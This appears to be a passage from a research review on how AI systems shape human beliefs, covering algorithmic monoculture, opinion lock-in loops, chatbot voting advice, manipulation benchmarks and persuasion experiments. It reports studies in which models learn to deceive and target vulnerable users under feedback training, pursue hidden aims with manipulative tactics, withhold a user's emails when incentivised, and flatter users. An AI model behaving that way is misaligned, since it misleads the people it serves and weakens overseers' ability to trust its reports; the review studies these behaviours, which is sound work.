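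To see why, suppose one of two competing firms uses an algorithm to choose candidates. Suppose also that the algorithm is just good enough that the other firm would do equally well by using it too or by keeping its human evaluator. That firm would do better with its human evaluator if its rival also used a human, because a human would leave better candidates for it to choose from. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm together. But if the algorithm is very slightly better than this, neither firm will give it up alone.

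The losses in the worked cases are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than if both had used people. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 when 0.552 was possible. The loss also disappears when the algorithm is much more accurate than people. Under Plackett–Luce, a well-known model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

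Later work supports a moderate reading. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, cite a proof that self-interested users of shared advice in matching markets achieve at least half the best possible total. That still allows a loss of up to half in the worst case.

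These totals measure the quality of the hires, not who gets left out. A good candidate whom the algorithm underrates may be turned down by every firm that uses it, whereas independent evaluators would have given her several chances. Something similar could happen to people who ask one chatbot to rank the same few flats for rent, but not to two readers who ask it for a novel, since a shop can sell them both the same book.

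### When an AI learns from the people it advises

This section has so far treated the adviser as fixed. But developers train new language models on recent writing and on users' reactions, some of which earlier models influenced. A view could then pass from users to an AI system and back, and be mistaken for new evidence each time.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop with one AI and a group of users who are trying to estimate some quantity. The users keep making their own noisy observations. At each step the AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each user combines the broadcast with their own evidence. The users mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source. Its answer already includes what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

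Whether this gets out of hand depends on three numbers. N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's stated belief as being as reliable as one's own. False beliefs become locked in when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on each round trip from users to AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, it is 1, and everyone still converges on the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, so confidence quadruples on each trip while new observations arrive only at a steady rate. Early errors soon count for so much that no later evidence can correct them.

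The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the final belief will be. That belief could be close to the truth if the AI pooled many users' early observations before confidence escalated.

The model may also make the threshold look easier to cross than it is, because every extra user adds to the AI's confidence. If the AI averaged its 100 users, giving each a weight of 0.01, the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to scale down their trust as groups grow. They also name forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion. Users would weaken the loop if they gave the AI's views less weight to account for what it had learned from them.

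Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small language model opinions on a topic from a Reddit debate forum and had them repeatedly consult an "authority", which was the same language model summarising their own views. On all four topics, the opinions bunched near one end of the scale. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and the copies received no new evidence, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but does not forecast how people would behave. The researchers also looked for signs of the loop in real chat logs and describe that evidence as preliminary.

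In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine how fast an AI system should learn from its users. In their model, people receive information once, at the start, then repeatedly average their views with those of their contacts and of an AI trained on everybody's beliefs. They always reach a consensus, with or without the AI, so the important question is how far that consensus is from the average of all the original information. The population is divided into a majority and a minority, and each group talks mostly within itself, which gives the majority's views too much weight even without the AI.

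When the AI updates quickly, it absorbs this imbalance and feeds it back. Below a certain speed, developers can choose a mix of training data that improves the consensus across a range of societies, but above that speed practically no mix does. To meet this standard, a mix has to help at every level of segregation in the range and for every degree of reliance on the AI, so failing it does not mean that a fast-updating AI usually makes things worse.

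In the model, if the majority is twice the size of the minority, the AI worsens the consensus whenever the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight, and the error grows as the groups become more segregated. Giving the minority extra weight does not reliably fix this. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but backfires at low or high ones.

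Acemoglu and colleagues find that several local systems, each trained on the people who know a particular topic, improve learning on every topic, and that replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one. Part of that advantage comes from the model's assumption that each local system learns only from the informed group and influences that group most. Specialised systems trained on the same web pages might not do as well.

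Thejaswi and colleagues apply similar mathematics to writing style, which can converge even where opinions don't. Each writer has a preferred style and moves some fraction of the way towards the AI's. If everyone moves 60% of the way, the difference between any two writers' styles shrinks to 40% of what it was. Retraining the AI on their writing changes the style they converge towards, but does not bring them closer together. Their styles become identical only if they give up their own preferences completely.

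Retraining looks less dangerous here than in the lock-in model mainly because each writer has a fixed preference that exposure does not change. Users in the lock-in model have no such preference, because their growing confidence outweighs their own observations. How firmly real people hold on to their own views has to be measured and cannot be determined from these models. Thejaswi and colleagues say that their simulations are not calibrated forecasts.

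Personalisation preserves more of the variety. If half of what each writer's AI learns comes from that writer and half from everyone, the remaining difference rises from 40% to about 57%. If all of it comes from the writer, the difference returns to 100%. For opinions, though, Qiu and colleagues point out that personalised AI systems replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, their condition for lock-in becomes λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, which a sycophantic chatbot and a trusting user could together meet. A million people with such chatbots might keep disagreeing with one another while each became harder to correct.

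## Tests of the models: their leanings, their tactics and the effects of training

Tests of a model without human participants can be repeated thousands of times by computer at little cost. The results depend heavily on the standard used to score the answers, such as political parties' known positions or a list of manipulative tactics, and on how closely the task resembles what people ask models to do.

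### Voting advice

Voters in many countries can use voting advice applications, websites that ask for their views on a list of policies and show which parties agree with them most. Researchers can compare a chatbot's advice with the results from these websites.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Each person had placed themselves on an 11-point scale for three issues (tax and social spending, immigration, and climate policy) and had rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The model had to tell each of them which party to vote for. The researchers then measured how far a party was from a voter:

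mismatch = sum over the three issues of (importance × distance between voter and party)

The party positions came from a survey of experts. Suppose a voter stands at 9 on immigration and rates the issue's importance at 5. A party at 6 adds 15 to the mismatch, and a party at 10 adds 5.

For just over half of the voters, the model picked a party that was a better match than the one they had voted for. It picked the same party for just over a third and a worse match for about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, but they are also the least likely to use a voting advice application.

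Gemini's advice still favoured some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters. The standard method, which picks the party with the smallest mismatch, would have recommended the AfD to 19% or 20%, and just under 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the socialist party Die Linke to less than 2%, compared with 5% for the standard method, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left–right scale. It usually got the voter's side of politics right but chose the wrong party on that side. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the standard method matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

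Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible explanations. The AfD may appear more often in the model's training text, or the model may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. The model may also favour a party that takes a strong stand on the voter's side over the party whose position is nearest to the voter's. Some political scientists think voters choose this way too, so part of the gap could be a difference of method rather than an error.

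The standard method is not neutral either. According to a review, *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), researchers using data from the Swiss application Smartvote found that seemingly small design choices can substantially change which party it recommends. But the operators of such applications usually publish their method, so anyone can criticise it. A voter who asks Gemini cannot find out which method produced the answer.

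The German figures call for caution for two further reasons. A better match on three issues may be a worse match overall, since people also vote on pensions, defence or whether they trust a candidate. Atkinson and Saproza also write that the model received only preferences and priorities, but their description of the files lists the party each person had voted for. If the model could see that column, its advice may have shifted towards people's actual votes.

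An audit by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), avoids part of the argument about what to measure bias against, because some of its test profiles had a known right answer. Before the October 2025 election, the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and a chatbot from the French company Mistral 1,500 invented voter profiles and asked for the three best-matching parties, as Al Jazeera reported in *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). According to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% with one of the chatbots. Several parties, including the Christian Democrats of the CDA, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

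The Dutch pattern resembles the German one. DutchNews.nl, in *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), described right-wing preferences of any kind being "hoovered up" by the PVV and left-wing ones by GroenLinks-PvdA. A conservative voter who would be happiest with a small Christian party is directed to the PVV instead. The advice looks plausible because the PVV is also right-wing, so the voter has little reason to question it.

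People also ask chatbots to write about politics without asking how to vote. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They paired each of 107 policy proposals with each of 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and letters, and worded each request in neutral, favourable and unfavourable terms. This gave 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model labelled each text on a five-step scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it.

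When the wording was neutral, the model behind ChatGPT wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. Grok also took more conservative positions than the other five models on migration, crime and gender. For example, on a scale from −2 to +2, it scored +1.2 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, and the others averaged about 0.

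Bruinsma and colleagues write that the output tends to converge towards the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. On the study's measure, that party was the closest to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The measure may also favour parties with mild views. Each party's position on a proposal was scored −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be 1 point from every mild position and 2 points from every strong one. It would therefore score as closest to the party with the fewest strong positions, even if it didn't lean towards that party. The researchers had not yet finished checking the labels against human judgement.

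The clearest Swedish result is that the models usually took the side a request named, doing so in 83% to 93% of the favourable versions and at least 97% of the unfavourable ones. People therefore mostly encounter a default slant when they do not say which side they want, and some of them will be undecided.

### How the choice of test changes the result

Many studies, nearly all based on questionnaires, have found that chatbots lean left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, argues that the lean depends on the test. Switzerland is a good place to compare tests because it has both a detailed political questionnaire and frequent referendums on which the parties issue official recommendations.

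Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left and least with the right. Barmettler then had eight leading models vote on 48 real referendums, using the government's official summaries, and most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. How far left a model was on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

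The models' apparent shift to the right between the two tests may reflect caution about approving proposals rather than a change in political views. Swiss left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will look centrist or conservative. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. That caution would not show up in a questionnaire, because someone can agree that childcare should be cheaper without supporting a particular bill at a particular cost.

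Language also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only half. The Mistral model's share of yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 votes. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the short German summaries but on only 13% of the full texts.

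The criticism also has limits. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two, which lowers agreement with every party, and Barmettler acknowledges that the effect of the scale cannot be fully separated from a real change in behaviour. Both tests also forced a one-word answer, which few users would ask for. Still, they show that a questionnaire score is a poor guide to what a model will do with a different task. The voting audits support this conclusion. Models that answer a questionnaire like moderate progressives can still send too many voters to a far-right party, because giving an opinion is a different task from matching a voter's views to a party.

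The 66 models came from five countries, but in the questionnaire results their positions on the left–right scale varied less than those of politicians within four of the six main Swiss parties. A user who asked another company's chatbot for a second opinion would often have received much the same answer.

### Tests of tactics and of support for agency

Tests of manipulative tactics usually involve three models. One plays the user or writes the user's messages, the second is the model being tested, and the third, the judge, scores its replies against written criteria.

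*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, is an early benchmark that tests chatbots for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. Its 660 prompts cover six categories, including brand bias, where a chatbot favours its own maker's products, and sneaking, where it changes the meaning of a text the user asked it to rephrase or summarise. Across 14 models, the judges found the pattern being tested in 48% of the conversations, ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking.

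The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these patterns, so 48% is not an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use. One of the six categories, harmful output such as advice on committing crimes, does not necessarily involve steering the user. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models support people's control over their own decisions. It used 500 single messages for each of six behaviours and covered 25 models, the newest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A score of 100% means the judge found no fault.

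| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user holds | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Points out the one false claim in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
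| Encouraging learning | Guides a student without giving the answer away | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |

Some of these scores depend on contestable ideas about agency. The woman who asks a chatbot to choose between two job offers has made her own decision to ask, yet a model that answers her loses points. The value manipulation test has a similar problem. Its invented users hold strange values, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, and would give up money for them. Anthropic's models scored lowest on this test, at 25%, because they tended to steer users back towards the conventional benefit. But a model that does this by honestly pointing out what the user would give up is using rational persuasion, not manipulation. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

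When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the AI judge's ratings matched their average more closely than individual people's ratings did. This could mean that the judge is reliable, but it also shows how much people disagree about what supports agency.

More recent tests use longer conversations. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a private objective in each of 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a smartwatch or planning a career. A second model played the user for four turns. A judge, who could also read the tested model's private reasoning, rated its use of 15 tactics from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, clearly above the other nine. Those four are among the more capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 is as capable and scored lower, so capability alone does not determine how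 much a model manipulates.

No model in the 13,000 conversations flatly denied a fact or insisted on a falsehood when challenged. Flattering feedback and subtler forms of deception were much more common. Yue and colleagues also changed the objectives of two models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to push a particular outcome or keep the user talking, it did more to make the user dependent on it and used more emotional blackmail. The same kind of instruction barely changed how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

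*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found no sign of a single ranking of models from most to least manipulative. The study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on six tasks, among them bargaining, debating and selling a defective product. The scoring mostly relied on fixed rules. In the sales task, for instance, a program compared the seller's answers with the product's true specifications, so no AI judge had to interpret them.

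How manipulative a model was on one task, relative to the others, barely predicted its rank on another. Across five of the tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales. With only six models, any single correlation is unreliable, but an average so close to zero over ten pairs of tasks is hard to reconcile with some models being much more manipulative than others across tasks.

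The sixth task is the closest to everyday use. An assistant sorted 20 emails for a product manager, who would never see the messages it archived. Hidden instructions stated that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, counted against the assistant's performance. Claude Opus 4.7 treated that topic like any other in nearly every version of the task. When the instructions explicitly permitted suppressing these messages, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of wrongly withholding messages was 72 percentage points higher for that topic than for others. Even when the instructions prohibited it, the gap was about 20 points.

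Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt has little effect unless the task rewards or punishes the model. That holds on average, but in the email task Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the stated incentive about as strongly as to explicit permission. A company that tells an assistant it will "be graded on user satisfaction" may therefore change the assistant's behavior.

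The broadest of the recent projects is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues. It combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, on topics from physical health to critical thinking, and tests ten leading models in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. In the cases that outside experts reviewed, the majority agreed with the AI judge 83.3% of the time. These figures describe how models treat people in general, and manipulation is only one part of that.

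None of these tests shows that anyone's decision changed. The German study calculates what would happen if voters followed the advice, but does not test whether they would. *CogManip* comes closest to measuring an effect, because its simulated user resisted less when the manipulation scores were higher (a correlation of −0.89). But that user was GPT-4o playing a character with assigned weaknesses, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that real people may resist in ways it does not reproduce. In tests with human participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's propensity to manipulate did not reliably predict how effectively it did so. A model might also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, which Zaman and colleagues did not measure.

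### How training can reward manipulation

Preference training can teach a model to mislead people if a misleading answer gets more approval than an honest one. Suppose an assistant fails to book a restaurant table. Users rate the honest message "I couldn't book it" 3 out of 10. They rate "your table is booked" 9 if they have not yet found out that it is false, and 1 if they have. The lie then gets a higher average rating if more than a quarter of users rate it before they find out. Training on those ratings would make the lie more likely, even though nobody at the company wants it and every user would object.

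Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several practical roles, including booking assistant and therapy chatbot. The models reliably learned to win good ratings through manipulation and deception, for example by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

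Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Spot checks can easily miss this, because an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The researchers also tried safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

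The experiment depended on simulated users, which limits what it proves, because the researchers decided how easily those users could be fooled. Later work supports the assumption that real people reward some undesirable behaviour in models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that sycophantic models endorse users' behaviour more often than human judges of the same situations do, yet users prefer and trust them more than less sycophantic ones. People also tend to give favourable ratings to conversations that weaken their agency. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that analyses of preference data suggest the training may reinforce sycophancy. This evidence concerns what raters reward, and does not establish that a product on the market has learned to single out vulnerable users.

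The finished models provide only indirect evidence of how training affected them. In Sturgeon and colleagues' test, the Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Developers could clearly produce the more reserved behaviour, and Sturgeon and colleagues suspect they had some incentive not to keep it. Only the company knows whether users' ratings played a part. The absence of flat denials in *CogManip* may also result from training. Yue and colleagues think safety training heavily penalises such blatant tactics and so leaves the vaguer ones, which would resemble what Williams and colleagues saw when their filters backfired.

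Training can also remove manipulative behaviour, or at least keep it rare. GPT-5.4's low score in *CogManip* and Claude Opus 4.7's even-handed sorting of the emails are hard to explain any other way, since both models are clearly capable of more manipulation than they showed. Neither result guarantees good behaviour on other tasks, because a model's rank on one task did little to predict its rank on another.

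Political slant may have a similar origin. Barmettler cites research in which models started near the political centre and moved left during instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In other research Barmettler cites, preference training shifted models' opinions towards those of liberal, higher-income people. Barmettler adds that Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to the questionnaire, which is evidence against the training text as the cause. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models before and after tuning, because companies in both places may train on much of the same web text. The before-and-after comparison also fits the idea that raters can pass on their own leanings by preferring answers that sound right to them.

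## Experiments in which the AI is told to change someone's mind

Researchers test whether a model's tactics work on people by giving it a side to argue for, letting it talk to participants, and comparing their views and choices with those of a similar group who had no such conversation.

### Gemini 3 Pro against information cards

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the topic, they said how far they supported a policy, how they would split $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly chose how each person would learn more:

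- Some people turned over six information cards that together favoured one side.
- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, whose system prompt gave it a side to argue for without revealing this goal. The prompt told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- Some talked to the same model with a prompt that also told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, participants gave their view again. They then faced decisions they believed were real. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake an extra dollar on the investment plan they had just made. In health they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the funds, supplements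 and campaign groups did not exist.

Akbulut and colleagues measured two kinds of change in belief. People who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral or on the same side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

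| Outcome | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: would sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened choice | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
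| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller. More people signed petitions and staked their bonus after talking to the model, but the differences in donations, requests for advice and supplement trials could easily be due to chance.

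The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. In finance, 327 people switched funds after talking to the model told to manipulate and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327 ÷ 175, or about 1.87. Among people given the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were about 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.4, but people who talked to the model were less than twice as likely to switch as those given the cards (65% against 35%).

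The cards were also one-sided, so these figures measure only the effect of a one-sided conversation beyond that of the cards. The conversation's full influence could be larger. In finance, where the cards summarised analysts' opinions, they strengthened only 17% of people's choices, compared with 58% in health. Part of the model's success in finance may therefore be due to weak cards.

In health, the cards sometimes did better than the model. They strengthened the preferences of 58% of participants, compared with 50% for the model given only a goal. Only the model told to manipulate got more people to switch supplements than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics made the model stiff and repetitive, and participants rated it as less knowledgeable and less helpful on health than on the other topics. The health cards were also written as reviews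 from other users, which may have been more appealing than a chatbot.

### More manipulation without more influence

An AI judge checked the model's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal, but the two prompts had practically the same effect on people's views, petitions and donations. This is the main reason for concluding that how often a model uses manipulative cues (its propensity) does not reliably predict how much it influences people (its efficacy).

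However, telling the model to manipulate made a clear difference to three of the twelve outcomes in the table, all in finance or health, where the researchers did not count cues. Manipulative tactics may therefore matter more for some decisions than for others.

The results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned some group or cast doubt on institutions and other sources of information. No tactic was linked to what people did. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

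When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing manipulative cues rose to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a hidden goal. The share was 1.9% when the model was asked to help the simulated person decide. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how often a model manipulates real people, though a hidden goal still made manipulation much more common than a request for help did.

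Participants generally did not see the model as an opponent. In the finance experiments, they gave each version of the chatbot an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 on whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no clear difference. On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more willing to sign, pay or ask for advice. This does not establish that AI has more or less influence in India, because the country comparisons combined people who had talked to the model with people who had only read the cards, and because Indian participants saw different policies and funds. Still, these differences are a good reason not to assume that a test on British and American volunteers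 predicts results elsewhere.

### Hidden aims and taught tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the AI bad choices to promote, whereas the model in the experiments above could be arguing for a sensible one. The 233 participants worked through imaginary situations involving either purchases or emotional problems. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product far beyond one's needs or responding to a conflict by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent, and rated them again.

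Each participant interacted with one of three agents. A neutral agent tried to serve the user. A manipulative agent secretly aimed to promote a harmful option. A third agent had the same kind of aim, plus tactics from the psychological literature such as charm, guilt trips and diversion.

In the financial situations, participants moved towards a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative agent, 60% with the agent taught tactics, and 28% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives the neutral figure as 36%.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%. Participants were also less likely to switch to the best option with either manipulative agent, doing so in about 5% of financial cases, compared with 32% with the neutral agent.

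The taught tactics therefore added little. A capable model can already sell things, and giving it a hidden aim was enough to make it do so. But the comparison is rough, because the 233 participants were split into six groups of about 39, too few to detect a modest difference. In the ratings, the tactics seemed to strengthen the influence in financial situations and weaken it in emotional ones.

The tactics may also have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial situations, 29% of people who met the agent with taught tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who met the other manipulative agent. Even so, 79% of people found the agent with taught tactics helpful. In the emotional situations, fewer than one person in ten mentioned a motive with either manipulative agent.

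The purchases were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by following bad advice and had little reason to check it. The results are better evidence that people fail to notice a hidden aim than that 60% of real shoppers would buy the wrong thing.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Most research in this area concerns open argument, usually about politics. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between people the model tried to persuade and people who had no persuasive conversation.

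The researchers varied the models' instructions to compare persuasion strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the best result among eight strategies. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences and listen without judging.

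The researchers tested personalisation by giving some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and by training others on data that included age, gender and party. It added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. By comparison, a later version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, apparently because OpenAI had trained it differently.

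However, Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Knowing someone's personality may help a persuader more than knowing their age and political party. Personalisation may also add less in a conversation, since people reveal what matters to them as they talk.

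The number of factual claims mattered more. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between all the versions tested. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the AI in experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) with voters in the US, Canada and Poland also persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

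The correlation between persuasiveness and the number of claims could reflect another feature of the more persuasive models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing the cause. Their AI systems first beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had prepared for an average of eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received coaching.

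Making messages shorter and slower also changes things other than the number of claims, but participants' ratings suggest that the main loss was information. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

This is less encouraging for people's agency than it first looks. Rational persuasion relies on facts and evidence, but few people can weigh 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. The AI also chooses all of the claims to support one side, as the chatbot in the bypass example did.

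### How accurate the persuasive claims were

Many of the claims were also wrong. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the later GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

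Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such an AI would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation in the study.

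The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims gave no extra benefit. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

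People did not notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the companies that build and deploy the AI.

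### Persuading people of things that are false

Quiz questions have correct answers, so researchers can tell whether a person who changed their mind is better or worse off, which is often hard to tell with political opinions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-choice questions while chatting with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for being persuasive. On roughly half the questions, chosen at random, the partner argued for the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

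Quiz takers chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% of the time when a person did. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a person did. Claude's advantage was larger when it was misleading people, although there was little room to improve on 85%. These figures include people who would have given that answer anyway, so the drop from 89% to 46% doesn't show that the truth is easier to argue for.

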